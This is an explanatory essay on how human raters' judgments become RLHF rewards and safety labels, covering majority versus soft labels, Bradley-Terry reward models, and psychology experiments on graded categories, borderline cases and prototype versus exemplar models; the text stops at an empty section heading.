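# Graded Concepts and Rater Disagreement in the Human Labels That Train AI Systems

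## How human labels become an AI system's reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. A language model trained only to predict text will continue a question with more text, which may not be an answer. To turn the model into an assistant, developers pay people, called raters, to judge which of two answers is better, and they convert those judgments into a numerical reward for further training. Raters also label requests and answers as safe or harmful so that developers can build filters, and they score finished systems.

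Raters make these judgments with ordinary words such as "helpful", "harmful" and "honest", which people apply by degrees. Nearly everyone would call bomb-making instructions harmful. Lock-picking instructions are a borderline case, on which competent speakers may disagree and a single speaker may waver. Yet training usually gives each item a single label. Researchers in psychology, statistics and machine learning have studied what this loses, and whether methods that keep the disagreement produce better systems than methods that average it out. The answer depends heavily on where in the pipeline the disagreement is lost, so it helps to follow one request from start to finish.

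### From several raters to one label

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two common painkillers are safe to take together. Answer A gives the usual doses and lists who should avoid the combination. Answer B tells the user to ask a pharmacist.

Raters compare responses under written instructions. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, draws on leaked OpenAI documents to describe how contractors read a real user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several responses. One guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", all of which are matters of degree. The answer scales are often graded too. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no tie option. Anthropic,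 like some other developers, then reduced the graded answers to a binary label, chosen or rejected, before training on them.

Companies rarely publish how they merge several raters' answers, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA does it for more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Three to five raters score each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The researchers discard the pair if any rater finds neither response valid. Otherwise they keep the three scores that are closest together. If those three differ by more than two points, they discard the pair. If not, they average the three and round to a whole number. They don't use pairs that round to zero to train the reward model.

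If five raters score the painkiller answers −2, −1, −1, +1 and +2, the procedure keeps the first three scores and records "A slightly better", so the label doesn't show that two of the five disagreed. If three raters give −1, −1 and +1, the average rounds to zero and the procedure drops the pair from training. Wang and colleagues explain that a large spread suggests an overly subjective task or raters who missed something. The procedure treats these very different faults alike. For the predecessor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that the vendor and the research team excluded about half of all annotations.

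Merging several raters' labels into one has good precedent. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports that raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, and that taking the most common answer of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is an improvement if the researchers' answer is the right one. The study also found that the reward model did better when trained with the labels that raters gave with low confidence than without them. Disagreement is common in other datasets too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that raters chose opposite winners on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, leaving aside pairs where everyone was indifferent or nearly so.

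### From labels to scores

The next step is to fit a reward model, which is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score r, for each answer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

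For a pair with one recorded winner, the training loss is

loss = −ln P(winner preferred to loser)

and training adjusts the reward model until the average loss over all pairs is as low as it can get. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Nothing in it requires a single winner, though. Christiano and colleagues stored each judgment as a distribution over the two options, with everything on one side for a clear choice and half on each side for a tie. If q is the share of raters who chose A, and P is the model's probability for A, the general loss is

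loss = −q ln P − (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

Suppose ten raters judge the painkiller answers, and six choose A and four choose B. A soft label records the share who chose A, so q = 0.6. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is P − q, which reaches zero when P = 0.6, at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A majority label sets q = 1, so the slope is P − 1. This is negative at every finite gap, so a larger gap always lowers the loss.

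| Vote | Label kept | Target for P | Gap at which the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | soft | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 to 4 | soft | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 6 to 4 | majority | 1 | as large as the model can produce |
| 10 to 0 | either | 1 | as large as the model can produce |

After a majority vote, a narrow win and a unanimous one become the same training example. In practice, the gap between the two responses' rewards stays finite because one network has to fit thousands of other pairs and because, as Lambert notes, developers usually stop after one pass through the data. Some developers, including Wang and colleagues, also weight the loss by the strength of preference. A slight preference then counts for less in training, but the model is still trained to predict that the preferred response is certain to win.

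The distortion here comes from taking a majority vote. If a developer enters the ten judgments as ten separate records, six with A as winner and four with B, the total loss is again lowest at a gap of 0.41. Sending each pair to a single rater has a similar effect over a large dataset, because about 60% of the records for pairs like this one will favor the answer like A. Majority votes overstate the preference. When each rater has a 60% chance of choosing A, a majority of three chooses A 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%, which moves the best gap from 0.41 to 0.61 and then 0.77. If a developer hires more raters per item but keeps only the winner, the majority becomes more reliable, but the labels reflect less accurately how people divide.

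### From scores to behavior

The last step trains the system on the scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established this approach with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and every pair within a ranking became a comparison for training the reward model. The system then wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with weight β kept the system from moving far from its starting point.

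Under such a penalty, the ideal end point of training multiplies the system's starting odds of giving A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). With β at 1, a score gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a system that started out equally likely to give either answer would end up matching the raters' 60 to 40 split. With β at 0.1, the same gap multiplies the odds by about 58. A soft label therefore preserves the raters' split in the reward, but the finished system may not reflect it.

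Safety labels involve fewer steps. Raters answer yes or no to a question such as whether a request is harmful, and the developer trains a classifier to output a probability p of "yes". The usual loss is −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p), where y is the label. Lambert gives this form for labeling answers correct or incorrect, and it applies unchanged to safety labels. If six raters in ten answer "yes", a soft label trains the classifier toward p = 0.6 and a majority label trains it toward p = 1. If the developer then sets the cut-off for blocking at 0.8, the classifier blocks the request only if it has learned the majority label.

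The question raters are asked can be too vague to use. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

### What a single label takes for granted

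Treating the majority answer as the truth about an item involves four assumptions about the category:

- Each item is either in it or out of it.
- Everyone draws the line in the same place.
- Everyone uses the same criteria.
- Each person would give the same answer if asked again.

The first comes entirely from the practice of taking a majority. Both losses above accept any share between 0 and 1, and *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that using the Bradley-Terry model does not mean claiming that human values are literally a single number.

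Majority voting also assumes that raters share a threshold for "harmful", and this assumption matters far more for safety labels than for preference labels. Two raters have a threshold difference when they agree that one answer is riskier than another but disagree about how risky an answer must be to count as harmful. They pick the same answer when asked which is safer, because they can compare answers without a threshold. But they may disagree when asked whether the riskier answer is harmful, and the majority label then applies the middle rater's threshold to everyone.

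The formula itself assumes that raters share criteria, because it gives each answer one score and has no term for who is judging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a scalar reward, transitive preferences and the absence of rater effects among the formula's assumptions. A rater who values full information will prefer answer A about the painkillers, and one who values caution will prefer B. This is a criterion difference. A pooled reward, meaning one score fitted to everyone's labels together, can reflect how many people chose A but not that they were judging by different standards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that when different attributes decide different comparisons, preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, even with soft labels.

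The formula allows for raters who change their answers on repeated questions better than the vote does, because it treats answers as partly random and requires only that raters waver less as the score gap grows. Christiano and colleagues thought even this was too tidy, so they also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Real raters waver a good deal. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared scores for pairs of harmful prompts that meant the same thing in different words. In 29% of cases, the same rater's two scores were more than 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The exact figure deserves little weight because only three such pairs of prompts were available. In another dataset, they also found a rater who scored an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

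### What "60% harmful" can mean

A soft label of 0.6 preserves more information than a majority label, but it doesn't show what produced the 0.6. The request could be harmful to degree 0.6, which makes it a middling example of a harmful request. In this case, called graded membership, raters would all place the request at about the same point on a scale, but a yes-or-no form forces them to round up or down, so they split. Alternatively, each rater could be 60% sure that the request is harmful, perhaps because it leaves out who is asking and why. Or six raters in ten could be certain that it is harmful and the other four certain that it is not.

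The training loss is the same in all three cases, but the sensible response differs. If raters are unsure, more context or time may settle the matter. If the population is divided, more context may change nothing, and someone has to decide whose judgment the system should follow. If an item is moderately harmful, a partial response may be appropriate, such as an answer that leaves out the riskiest details. A single round of yes-or-no votes is not enough to tell these cases apart. That requires repeat judgments from the same people, ratings of degree, statements of confidence, or enough labels per rater to reveal a pattern.

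Raters can also disagree because one of them is not trying. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that one contractor who had worked for several AI companies described either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output.

### Where human labels enter in 2026

Developers no longer rely on human raters alone. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer, and training can use the result directly. Elsewhere, AI models supply many of the labels. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which describes researchers turning from human raters to synthetic data and AI judges. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

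Human labeling is still a large business. Cox reports that OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work, and that the rules forbid all of them from using AI for the work. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Ghafouri and colleagues consider preference labels still central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, where software can seldom check the answer.

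People evaluate AI systems by voting directly between them. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that Arena, a company that grew out of a public site for such votes, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within roughly eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to businesses. Developers may also have an AI judge score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt, but people still help check how good judges and reward models are. RM-Bench, one benchmark that Wang and colleagues use, pairs answers from a strong AI model with copies containing planted errors, and people confirm which version is correct.

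Written guidelines steer all of this work, and outsiders seldom see them. OpenAI published its InstructGPT labeling instructions in 2022 and later deleted them. It also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. But Lambert points out that nobody outside the company can check how closely the labels follow the written rules, or how closely the trained model follows the labels.

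## Experiments on how people sort borderline cases

The classical view of concepts defines a category by a set of features that all its members have and nothing else has. A triangle, for example, is a closed figure with three straight sides, and every figure either is a triangle or isn't. If "harmful" worked like this, two raters who disagreed about a request could not both be right, and a majority vote might be a sensible way to find out who was. Psychologists and linguists have spent about fifty years testing whether everyday words work like "triangle".

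### Categories without definitions

Modern doubts that every concept has a strict definition start with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) what all games have in common. Many games have winners, but a child bouncing a ball off a wall neither wins nor loses. Some games take skill and others only luck. Wittgenstein found no feature that all games share, only overlapping similarities like those of build or gait among relatives, yet people use the word "game" without trouble.

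Rosch and Mervis (1975) measured this "family resemblance" by asking students to list the attributes of individual fruits, vehicles, pieces of furniture and so on. They weighted each attribute by the number of category members that had it, then scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. The items with the highest scores were also the ones people rated as most typical. Hardly any attribute applied to every member of a category, and one that did, such as "you eat it" for fruit, also applied to many other things.

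Around the same time, the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of containers of different widths and depths and asked them to name each one. As the containers got wider, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl", but there was no single width at which everyone switched. When Labov asked people to imagine the container full of mashed potatoes, they switched to "bowl" at smaller widths.

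Neither result quite settles whether categories have sharp boundaries. Rosch and Mervis measured typicality, but a poor example of a category may still belong to it completely. Labov asked people to name objects, but someone choosing between "cup" and "bowl" may think both words apply. To test for sharp boundaries directly, researchers have to ask people whether an item belongs to a category, yes or no, which is the same kind of question raters answer when they assign a safety label.

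### The same question a month later

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as apple and fruit, and asked whether each item was a member of the category. The students judged the whole list again a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The first group agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about whether bookends are furniture, and often changed their answers between sessions.

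*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that 17% of the answers differed from the majority answer for the item, and 12% changed between sessions. At that rate, the average student changed about 65 of 540 answers. The psychologist James Hampton and two colleagues later replicated the study and found that 19% of answers differed from the majority and 10% changed between sessions.

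These averages understate how much people waver on borderline items, because they include clear cases like chair. In the replication, disagreement rose to about 35% for items in the middle of the typicality scale, and about 18% of the answers to those items changed on the retest. Hampton's *Concepts as Prototypes* puts the rate of changed answers for borderline items in the original study at up to 25%. Ignorance explains only a little of this. Some people can't say whether a euglena (a single-celled organism) is an animal because they don't know what it is, but people also disagreed about whether a woman is an animal.

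The retest also helps show what a split vote means. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, gives the example of a group in which 60% say that chess is a sport. If everyone held a firm view, nobody would change their answer on the retest, but if everyone were equally unsure and said yes with a probability of 0.6, each person would change 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The real figures fall in between. For items with 35% disagreement, shared uncertainty would change roughly 45% of answers, but Hampton and colleagues observed changes in only 18%. This suggests that about 40% of the disagreement came from individuals wavering and the rest from lasting differences between people. The estimate is rough, and some students may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make them look more settled than they were.

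Verheyen and colleagues ran their own retest with 60 students in Leuven and 132 items, most of them borderline. After a month, students changed 16% of their answers for ordinary categories such as sports and 19% for improvised ones such as things to rescue from a burning house. These figures are a little high because they include switches to or from "unknown". Only eight items got the same answer from every student both times, and all eight were clear members, such as goldfish, tennis and hammer. Some changes seem to come from people switching criteria, for example from thinking of sport as competition to thinking of it as physical effort.

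To test whether people waver because a bare question gives them no reason to sort things one way or another, Hampton and colleagues gave some students a purpose for sorting. The purpose made almost no difference. One group sorted items for official uses, such as tax rules or environmental monitoring, and another for practical uses, such as a mail-order catalog where customers had to be able to find things. Disagreement stayed between 17% and 19% in every group, including the one with no stated purpose, and students kept about 90% of their answers on the retest.

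The researchers then had new students explain the purpose aloud before they started, in case the first group had skimmed the instructions. Students with an official purpose now disagreed more (21%) than those with a practical one (17%). The purpose did help in one case, where students who sorted tools for a department store's database agreed more than the others, apparently because they knew how such stores are laid out. These results give little reason to expect that telling raters what their labels are for will make them agree more. They are weaker evidence about detailed rules, which these students did not get.

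### Lies and harm

In 1981, the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay studied the word "lie," which carries more moral weight than "fish" or "tool." They proposed that a typical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight stories, one for each combination of elements present or absent, and asked people to what extent the character in each had lied. According to their summary, quoted on the blog hellog (2016), the story with all three elements scored by far the highest and the story with none by far the lowest. When one story had all the elements of another plus at least one more, most people rated it as more of a lie.

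In one story, a guest who has sat through a dismal dinner tells the hostess that it was a terrific party. The guest knows this is false but is being polite and isn't trying to convince anyone. Under a strict definition that requires an intent to deceive, this is not a lie, yet people gave such stories middling scores. They gave the most weight to the speaker's belief, less to the intent to deceive, and the least to actual falsity. Someone who considers falsity essential will therefore rank the stories differently from someone who looks mainly at belief, so their judgments differ in criteria as well as in degree.

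People may give falsity little weight partly because of how researchers ask the question. When the answer options discourage taking the speaker's point of view, people tend not to call a true statement a lie, even if the speaker meant to deceive. Raters who judge whether a chatbot's answer is honest have a further difficulty, because two of the three elements concern a speaker's mind. They may be able to tell from the text that a claim is false, but they have to decide what, if anything, would count as belief or intent in a chatbot.

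Similarly, in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that people compare acts to a template in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim, and that an act seems more harmful and more immoral the more closely it fits. A man beating a child fits the template better than a company misleading its investors, because the company's victims are harder to picture. Schein and Gray also think that finding an act immoral tends to make people see victims in it. If so, a rater who objects to a request on other grounds, such as disgust or politics, may sincerely label it harmful. Other psychologists dispute the theory's larger claim that all moral judgment comes down to perceived harm, but harm could be a matter of degree even if that claim is wrong.

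### When clear cases become rare

Where people draw a line also depends on what else they have seen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began to make blue dots rare for some of the students. Those students started calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who kept seeing the same mix showed no such change.

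The effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they made the change suddenly, and when they told students to be consistent and paid them for it. The payment may have helped a little, because the fitted effect was smaller in the paid group than in the group that got no instruction. Telling students to be consistent without paying them did not shrink the effect. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and students called fewer dots blue.

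Levari and colleagues then tested judgments closer to a rater's work. They showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces and asked whether each person was a threat. For half the students, the share of faces from the threatening half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and those students began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged non-threatening. Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed experiments. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and call it a remedy for itching. For some of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. Those students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the start.

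A rater's queue can change in the same way when filters improve or a new model stops producing the worst answers, leaving few clear violations. If raters respond as the students did, they will start to label more borderline items harmful. The recorded rate of harm will then fall more slowly than the real rate, and a developer may conclude that its safety work has stalled. A classifier trained on the later labels will also block requests that one trained on the earlier labels would have allowed, even if the same people applied the same guidelines throughout. The experiments tested students in single sessions rather than raters over months of paid work, so the size of the effect in a labeling project is unknown. The effect should be smaller when raters compare two answers, because comparisons don't need a cut-off.

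Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that most research on rare targets, much of it on visual search, finds the opposite shift, with people becoming more reluctant to report ambiguous items and missing more targets. Their experiments connect the difference to feedback. People who learn after each answer whether they were right tend to become more reluctant, while people who get no feedback tend to widen the category. Raters who work through a queue without feedback are in much the same position as the Harvard students. A project that constantly corrects its raters could lead them to miss real violations.

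The students who saw a stable mix kept the same standard, so one plausible remedy is to add known violations to the queue at a fixed rate. Levari and colleagues did not test this. Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers, suggested in a Harvard release carried by Medical Xpress (2018) that institutions may need mechanisms to guard against the shift, but said no one yet knew what would prevent it.

### How far people think others agree

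Lasting differences between people raise the question of how many different meanings people give the same word. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each person one animal or one US politician. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. People saw every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time.

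The researchers then used a statistical model to sort people into groups that answered alike. The model added a group only if the better fit justified the extra complexity, and it allowed for people's inconsistency so that noise alone would not create new groups. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate how many groups the sample had missed, Marti and colleagues used a method from ecology that estimates the number of unseen species from the number seen only once or twice. They conclude that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, gave similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery but split over whether they are graceful.

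These are differences in what people associate with a word, and they need not produce different category boundaries. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin will still agree on which animals are birds. The disagreement over seals may also be about "graceful" rather than "seal", as Marti and colleagues acknowledge. Their figure for agreement between people, which averaged 50% and ranged from 33% to 62%, is hard to interpret. They read it as the chance that two random people agree, but with only two possible answers that chance is at least about half, so 33% cannot be a simple match rate. It's therefore safer not to compare the 50% with the 88%.

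The most useful finding for labeling is that people often misjudge how many others share their view. After each answer, participants guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They guessed about two-thirds across most levels of actual agreement, and higher on questions where nearly everyone agreed. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared expected to be in the majority. This is a problem for guidelines that ask raters to judge what most people would find harmful. A rater in a small minority may follow that instruction faithfully and still report a personal view, without realizing that the item is contested.

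### The odd-number objection

In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman argued that typicality ratings do not show that category membership comes in degrees. They asked people to rate how good various numbers were as examples of "odd number". People rated 3 as a better example than 447, even after agreeing that a number is simply odd or not odd, so people evidently give graded ratings whether or not the category has degrees. Other critics similarly noted that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are fully birds.

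The objection also applies to harm scores. Suppose raters use a scale from 1 to 10, and score instructions for a large bomb 10 and instructions for a small one 8. They may think both are completely harmful, but that the instructions for the large bomb are worse or a more obvious example. They could also give the same scores if they thought the instructions for the small bomb only partly belonged in the harmful category.

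Armstrong and the Gleitmans are right about typicality ratings, and I think few researchers would now disagree, but their argument doesn't undermine the retest evidence.

The Princeton students in McCloskey and Glucksberg's study changed their minds about whether bookends are furniture, even though they knew what bookends are. By contrast, anyone who can divide by two will call 447 odd today and still call it odd next month. The students gave yes-or-no answers about membership, so the result doesn't depend on treating typicality as degree of membership.

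In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) concedes that terms with explicit definitions, such as "prime number" and "grandmother", are applied by rule. Hampton argues that most everyday words have no such definition, and that for these words typicality and membership both depend on how closely an item resembles the category. Typicality keeps rising with resemblance, while membership levels off once an item is similar enough. For example, everyone agrees that the top two notes on a piano are both high, and that one is higher than the other. When Hampton reanalyzed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, typicality predicted the share of "yes" answers well across 482 items. The exceptions included unfamiliar items and items such as whales, which look like fish but are mammals.

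In 1989, Lance Rips produced evidence that judgments of category membership don't always follow similarity. Rips asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Most (63%) said it was more likely to be a pizza, yet 69% of another group said it was more similar to a quarter. Hampton answers that the two categories have different thresholds, because an object has to resemble a quarter very closely to count as one, whereas pizzas vary. Hampton also found that resemblance can override a rule that people know. People were told about an animal that was born to two zebras but looked and behaved like a horse because of a special diet. Only a third said it was really a zebra.

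In *Concepts and Natural Language*, Hampton describes a 2004 study in which Zachary Estes asked people to judge whether an item was a full member, a partial member or a non-member of a category, and then to rate their confidence. They chose "partial" more often for human-made things such as furniture and weapons than for plants and animals, but they were also more confident about the human-made things. This suggests that "partial" didn't simply mean "I don't know". Within each domain, however, the items that drew more "partial" answers also drew lower confidence, so the results don't fully distinguish partial membership from uncertainty.

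### Whether a hidden line exists

The philosopher Timothy Williamson accepts that people waver over borderline cases but denies that this shows anything about the categories. Removing one grain of sand from a heap seems to leave a heap, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves none. Williamson argues that some exact number of grains makes a heap, but nobody can know which. In his view, how people use a word fixes its boundary in a way too complicated for any speaker to work out. Hampton compares this to asking people to rank rivers by length. They will disagree and contradict themselves, although every river has a length.

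Retests can't refute this view, because it also predicts that people will change their answers. Evidence on whether people defer to experts is slightly relevant, since deferring makes sense if there is a fact to know. Nick Braisby told people that a food such as salmon had been genetically modified and that biologists said it was, or was not, still salmon. People went along with the biologists about 75% of the time, where 50% would mean that the experts had no influence. This fell to 63% when the added genes came from an unrelated species. People went along with the opinion of other shoppers about 60% of the time. So people act to some extent as if experts know what salmon is, but they don't defer to them completely.

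Other philosophers reject the hidden line. Fuzzy logic lets a statement be true to a degree, so "he is tall" might be half true of a man of medium height. But then "he is tall and not tall" is also half true, when it should be false. Supervaluation theory avoids this problem. Under it, a statement is true if it holds at every acceptable cut-off for "tall" and false if it holds at none, so "he is tall and not tall" is false. Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee used this idea to define degrees of membership. If the acceptable cut-offs for "tall" run evenly from 170 to 180 centimeters, a man of 172 centimeters counts as tall under a fifth of them, so he is tall to degree 0.2.

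These theories imply different interpretations of a 60-to-40 vote. If Williamson is right, the vote is evidence about a fact, and taking the majority is reasonable as long as people don't all err in the same direction, though nobody could check whether they do. If supervaluation is right and the item is borderline, both groups are using the word correctly, and a majority label creates a boundary that the word doesn't have. On the fuzzy view, the item might be harmful to degree 0.6, though Hampton warns against inferring the degree directly from the vote. Verheyen and colleagues write that researchers now attribute such differences to competent people applying a vague word in different ways, rather than to mistakes.

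### From fish and furniture to harm

Some parts of a single safety judgment probably have a factual answer and others don't. Charles Kalish found in 1995 that people were more inclined to see the classification of animals and plants as a matter of fact, and that of human-made things as a matter of opinion. The students Hampton and colleagues tested also disagreed less about plants, animals and foods (15%) than about tools, furniture, sports and sciences (21%). Whether two painkillers together damage the liver is a pharmacological question, and raters who disagree about it could look it up. How small a risk has to be before an answer stops being harmful is more a matter of opinion, like whether bookends are furniture.

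The fish and furniture experiments are good evidence that people who change their answers aren't necessarily careless. The students knew the words and most of the items and had nothing at stake, yet they changed about one answer in ten. A developer that treats every changed answer as an error will penalize some of its careful raters.

The percentages from these experiments don't carry over to AI labeling. The researchers chose lists with many borderline items, so the 17% disagreement depends on those lists as much as on the people. Raters would disagree less on routine requests and could disagree more on deliberately tricky ones. They also read long exchanges, where they can miss a sentence, and they bring moral and political convictions to the content that people don't have about items such as bookends. The ethics-board experiment is the closest to safety labeling, but Levari and colleagues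 picked the proposals on which an earlier group of raters had disagreed least, and real requests aren't selected that way before they reach a rater.

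## Prototype and exemplar models tested on label distributions

The experiments on borderline cases show that people split over some items, but they don't explain why one item splits 60 to 40 and another 90 to 10. Two well-developed theories in psychology predict these splits. Both assume that people judge a new item by its similarity to what they already know about a category. In a prototype model, people compare the item with a summary of the category, usually its average member. In an exemplar model, they compare it with the individual members they remember.

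### From similarity to a probability

Both theories place items in a space of features where similar items lie close together. For a safety label, one feature might be how severe the possible harm is. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

With c = 1, similarity is 1 at a distance of zero, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 3. A larger c makes it fall faster, so that only close matches count. The chance that someone chooses a label is the item's similarity to that category, S, as a share of its similarity to all the categories on offer:

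P(unsafe) = S(unsafe) / (S(unsafe) + S(safe))

The theories differ only in how they calculate S. In a prototype model, S(unsafe) is the item's similarity to a single point, the average of the unsafe cases. In the exemplar model that the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986, it is a sum over every unsafe case in memory:

S(unsafe) = sum of exp(−c × distance to each stored unsafe case)

With two categories, the prototype model has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, except that the probability depends on the difference between two distances rather than two scores.

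Suppose a rater has learned from six example requests on a severity scale. The safe ones lie at 1, 2 and 3, and the unsafe ones at 5.5, 8.5 and 10, so the prototypes are 2 and 8. A new request lies at 5. It is exactly 3 away from each prototype, and the prototype model gives it a 50% chance of the label "unsafe". The exemplar model needs all six distances:

| Stored case | Label | Distance from 5 | Similarity (c = 1) |
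|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | 4 | 0.018 |
| 2 | safe | 3 | 0.050 |
| 3 | safe | 2 | 0.135 |
| 5.5 | unsafe | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| 8.5 | unsafe | 3.5 | 0.030 |
| 10 | unsafe | 5 | 0.007 |

The similarities add up to about 0.20 for safe and 0.64 for unsafe, so the chance of "unsafe" is 0.64/0.84, or about 76%. Nearly all of the unsafe similarity comes from the case at 5.5.

Labeling instructions usually include examples, and the two theories imply different advice about choosing them. If the unsafe examples were at 7, 8 and 9 instead, their average would still be 8 and the prototype model would still predict 50%, but the exemplar model's prediction would drop from 76% to 50%. So if people work from remembered cases, an example close to the line can determine how raters label the requests near it, while an extreme example has almost no effect on how they label the requests they find hard.

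The number of examples matters too. Listing each safe case twice would not move the prototypes, but it would double S(safe) and cut the exemplar model's prediction to 61%. A rater who had forgotten the case at 5.5 would have only a 15% chance of answering "unsafe". Two careful raters with the same values could therefore disagree for months because they remember different examples.

Real requests have many features, and most versions of both models give each feature a weight. Raters who use different weights have a criterion difference.

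### Half a million judgments of small photographs

Exemplar models have usually outperformed prototype models in laboratory experiments. In most of those experiments, people learned artificial categories of simple items that varied in a few features, such as the size and angle of a shape. With enough practice, people can learn oddly shaped boundaries between such categories. An exemplar model can reproduce those boundaries, but a simple prototype model can't.

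In *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) tested whether this holds for photographs. They used 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard computer-vision dataset with ten categories such as bird, cat, ship and truck. About 2,570 people recruited online each sorted 200 images into the ten categories. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments, about 50 per image. People agreed on most images, and they most often confused cats with dogs, horses with deer, and cars with trucks.

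To apply either theory, the researchers had to turn each image into a list of numbers. They tried five methods, from using raw pixels to extracting internal features from two existing object-recognition networks. They fitted each model to some of the human answers and tested it on the rest. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of theory. Both theories predicted people's answers well with features from the two networks and poorly with the other three methods.

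With good features, the prototype and exemplar models did about equally well. An earlier draft, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), claimed that prototype models outperformed exemplar models, but the published version reports only that they perform comparably. Even a tie is surprising, because a prototype model compares each image with one point per category, while the exemplar model compares it with 1,000 stored images.

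The prototype models that did well had also learned from human answers how much weight to give each feature. The simplest version, which couldn't adjust the weights, did worse than the recognition networks' output probabilities. The better models improved on those probabilities mainly for ambiguous images. The best prototype model identified people's second most common answer about 3 percentage points more often than the network alone, and 2 points more often than the exemplar model.

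Battleday and colleagues used simulations to explain why the laboratory results didn't carry over. When items have few features and the categories are complicated, exemplar models come to outperform prototype models as the number of training cases grows. When items have many features, simple boundaries can separate the categories in many more ways, and the advantage disappears. The researchers add that the comparison may favor prototypes, because the networks were trained to produce features that simple boundaries can separate. However, the two theories also performed about equally on raw pixels, which involve no such training.

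It's unclear which result applies better to labeling. Requests to a chatbot vary in many ways, as photographs do. But a new rater who has just studied a dozen worked examples is in some ways more like a laboratory subject than like someone who has seen thousands of dogs.

The 50 or so judgments of each CIFAR-10H image come from different people, so a split vote doesn't show whether individual raters waver between labels or consistently disagree with each other. A model fitted to these pooled answers describes an average rater and could fit perfectly without describing any actual person.

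### Between one prototype and every example

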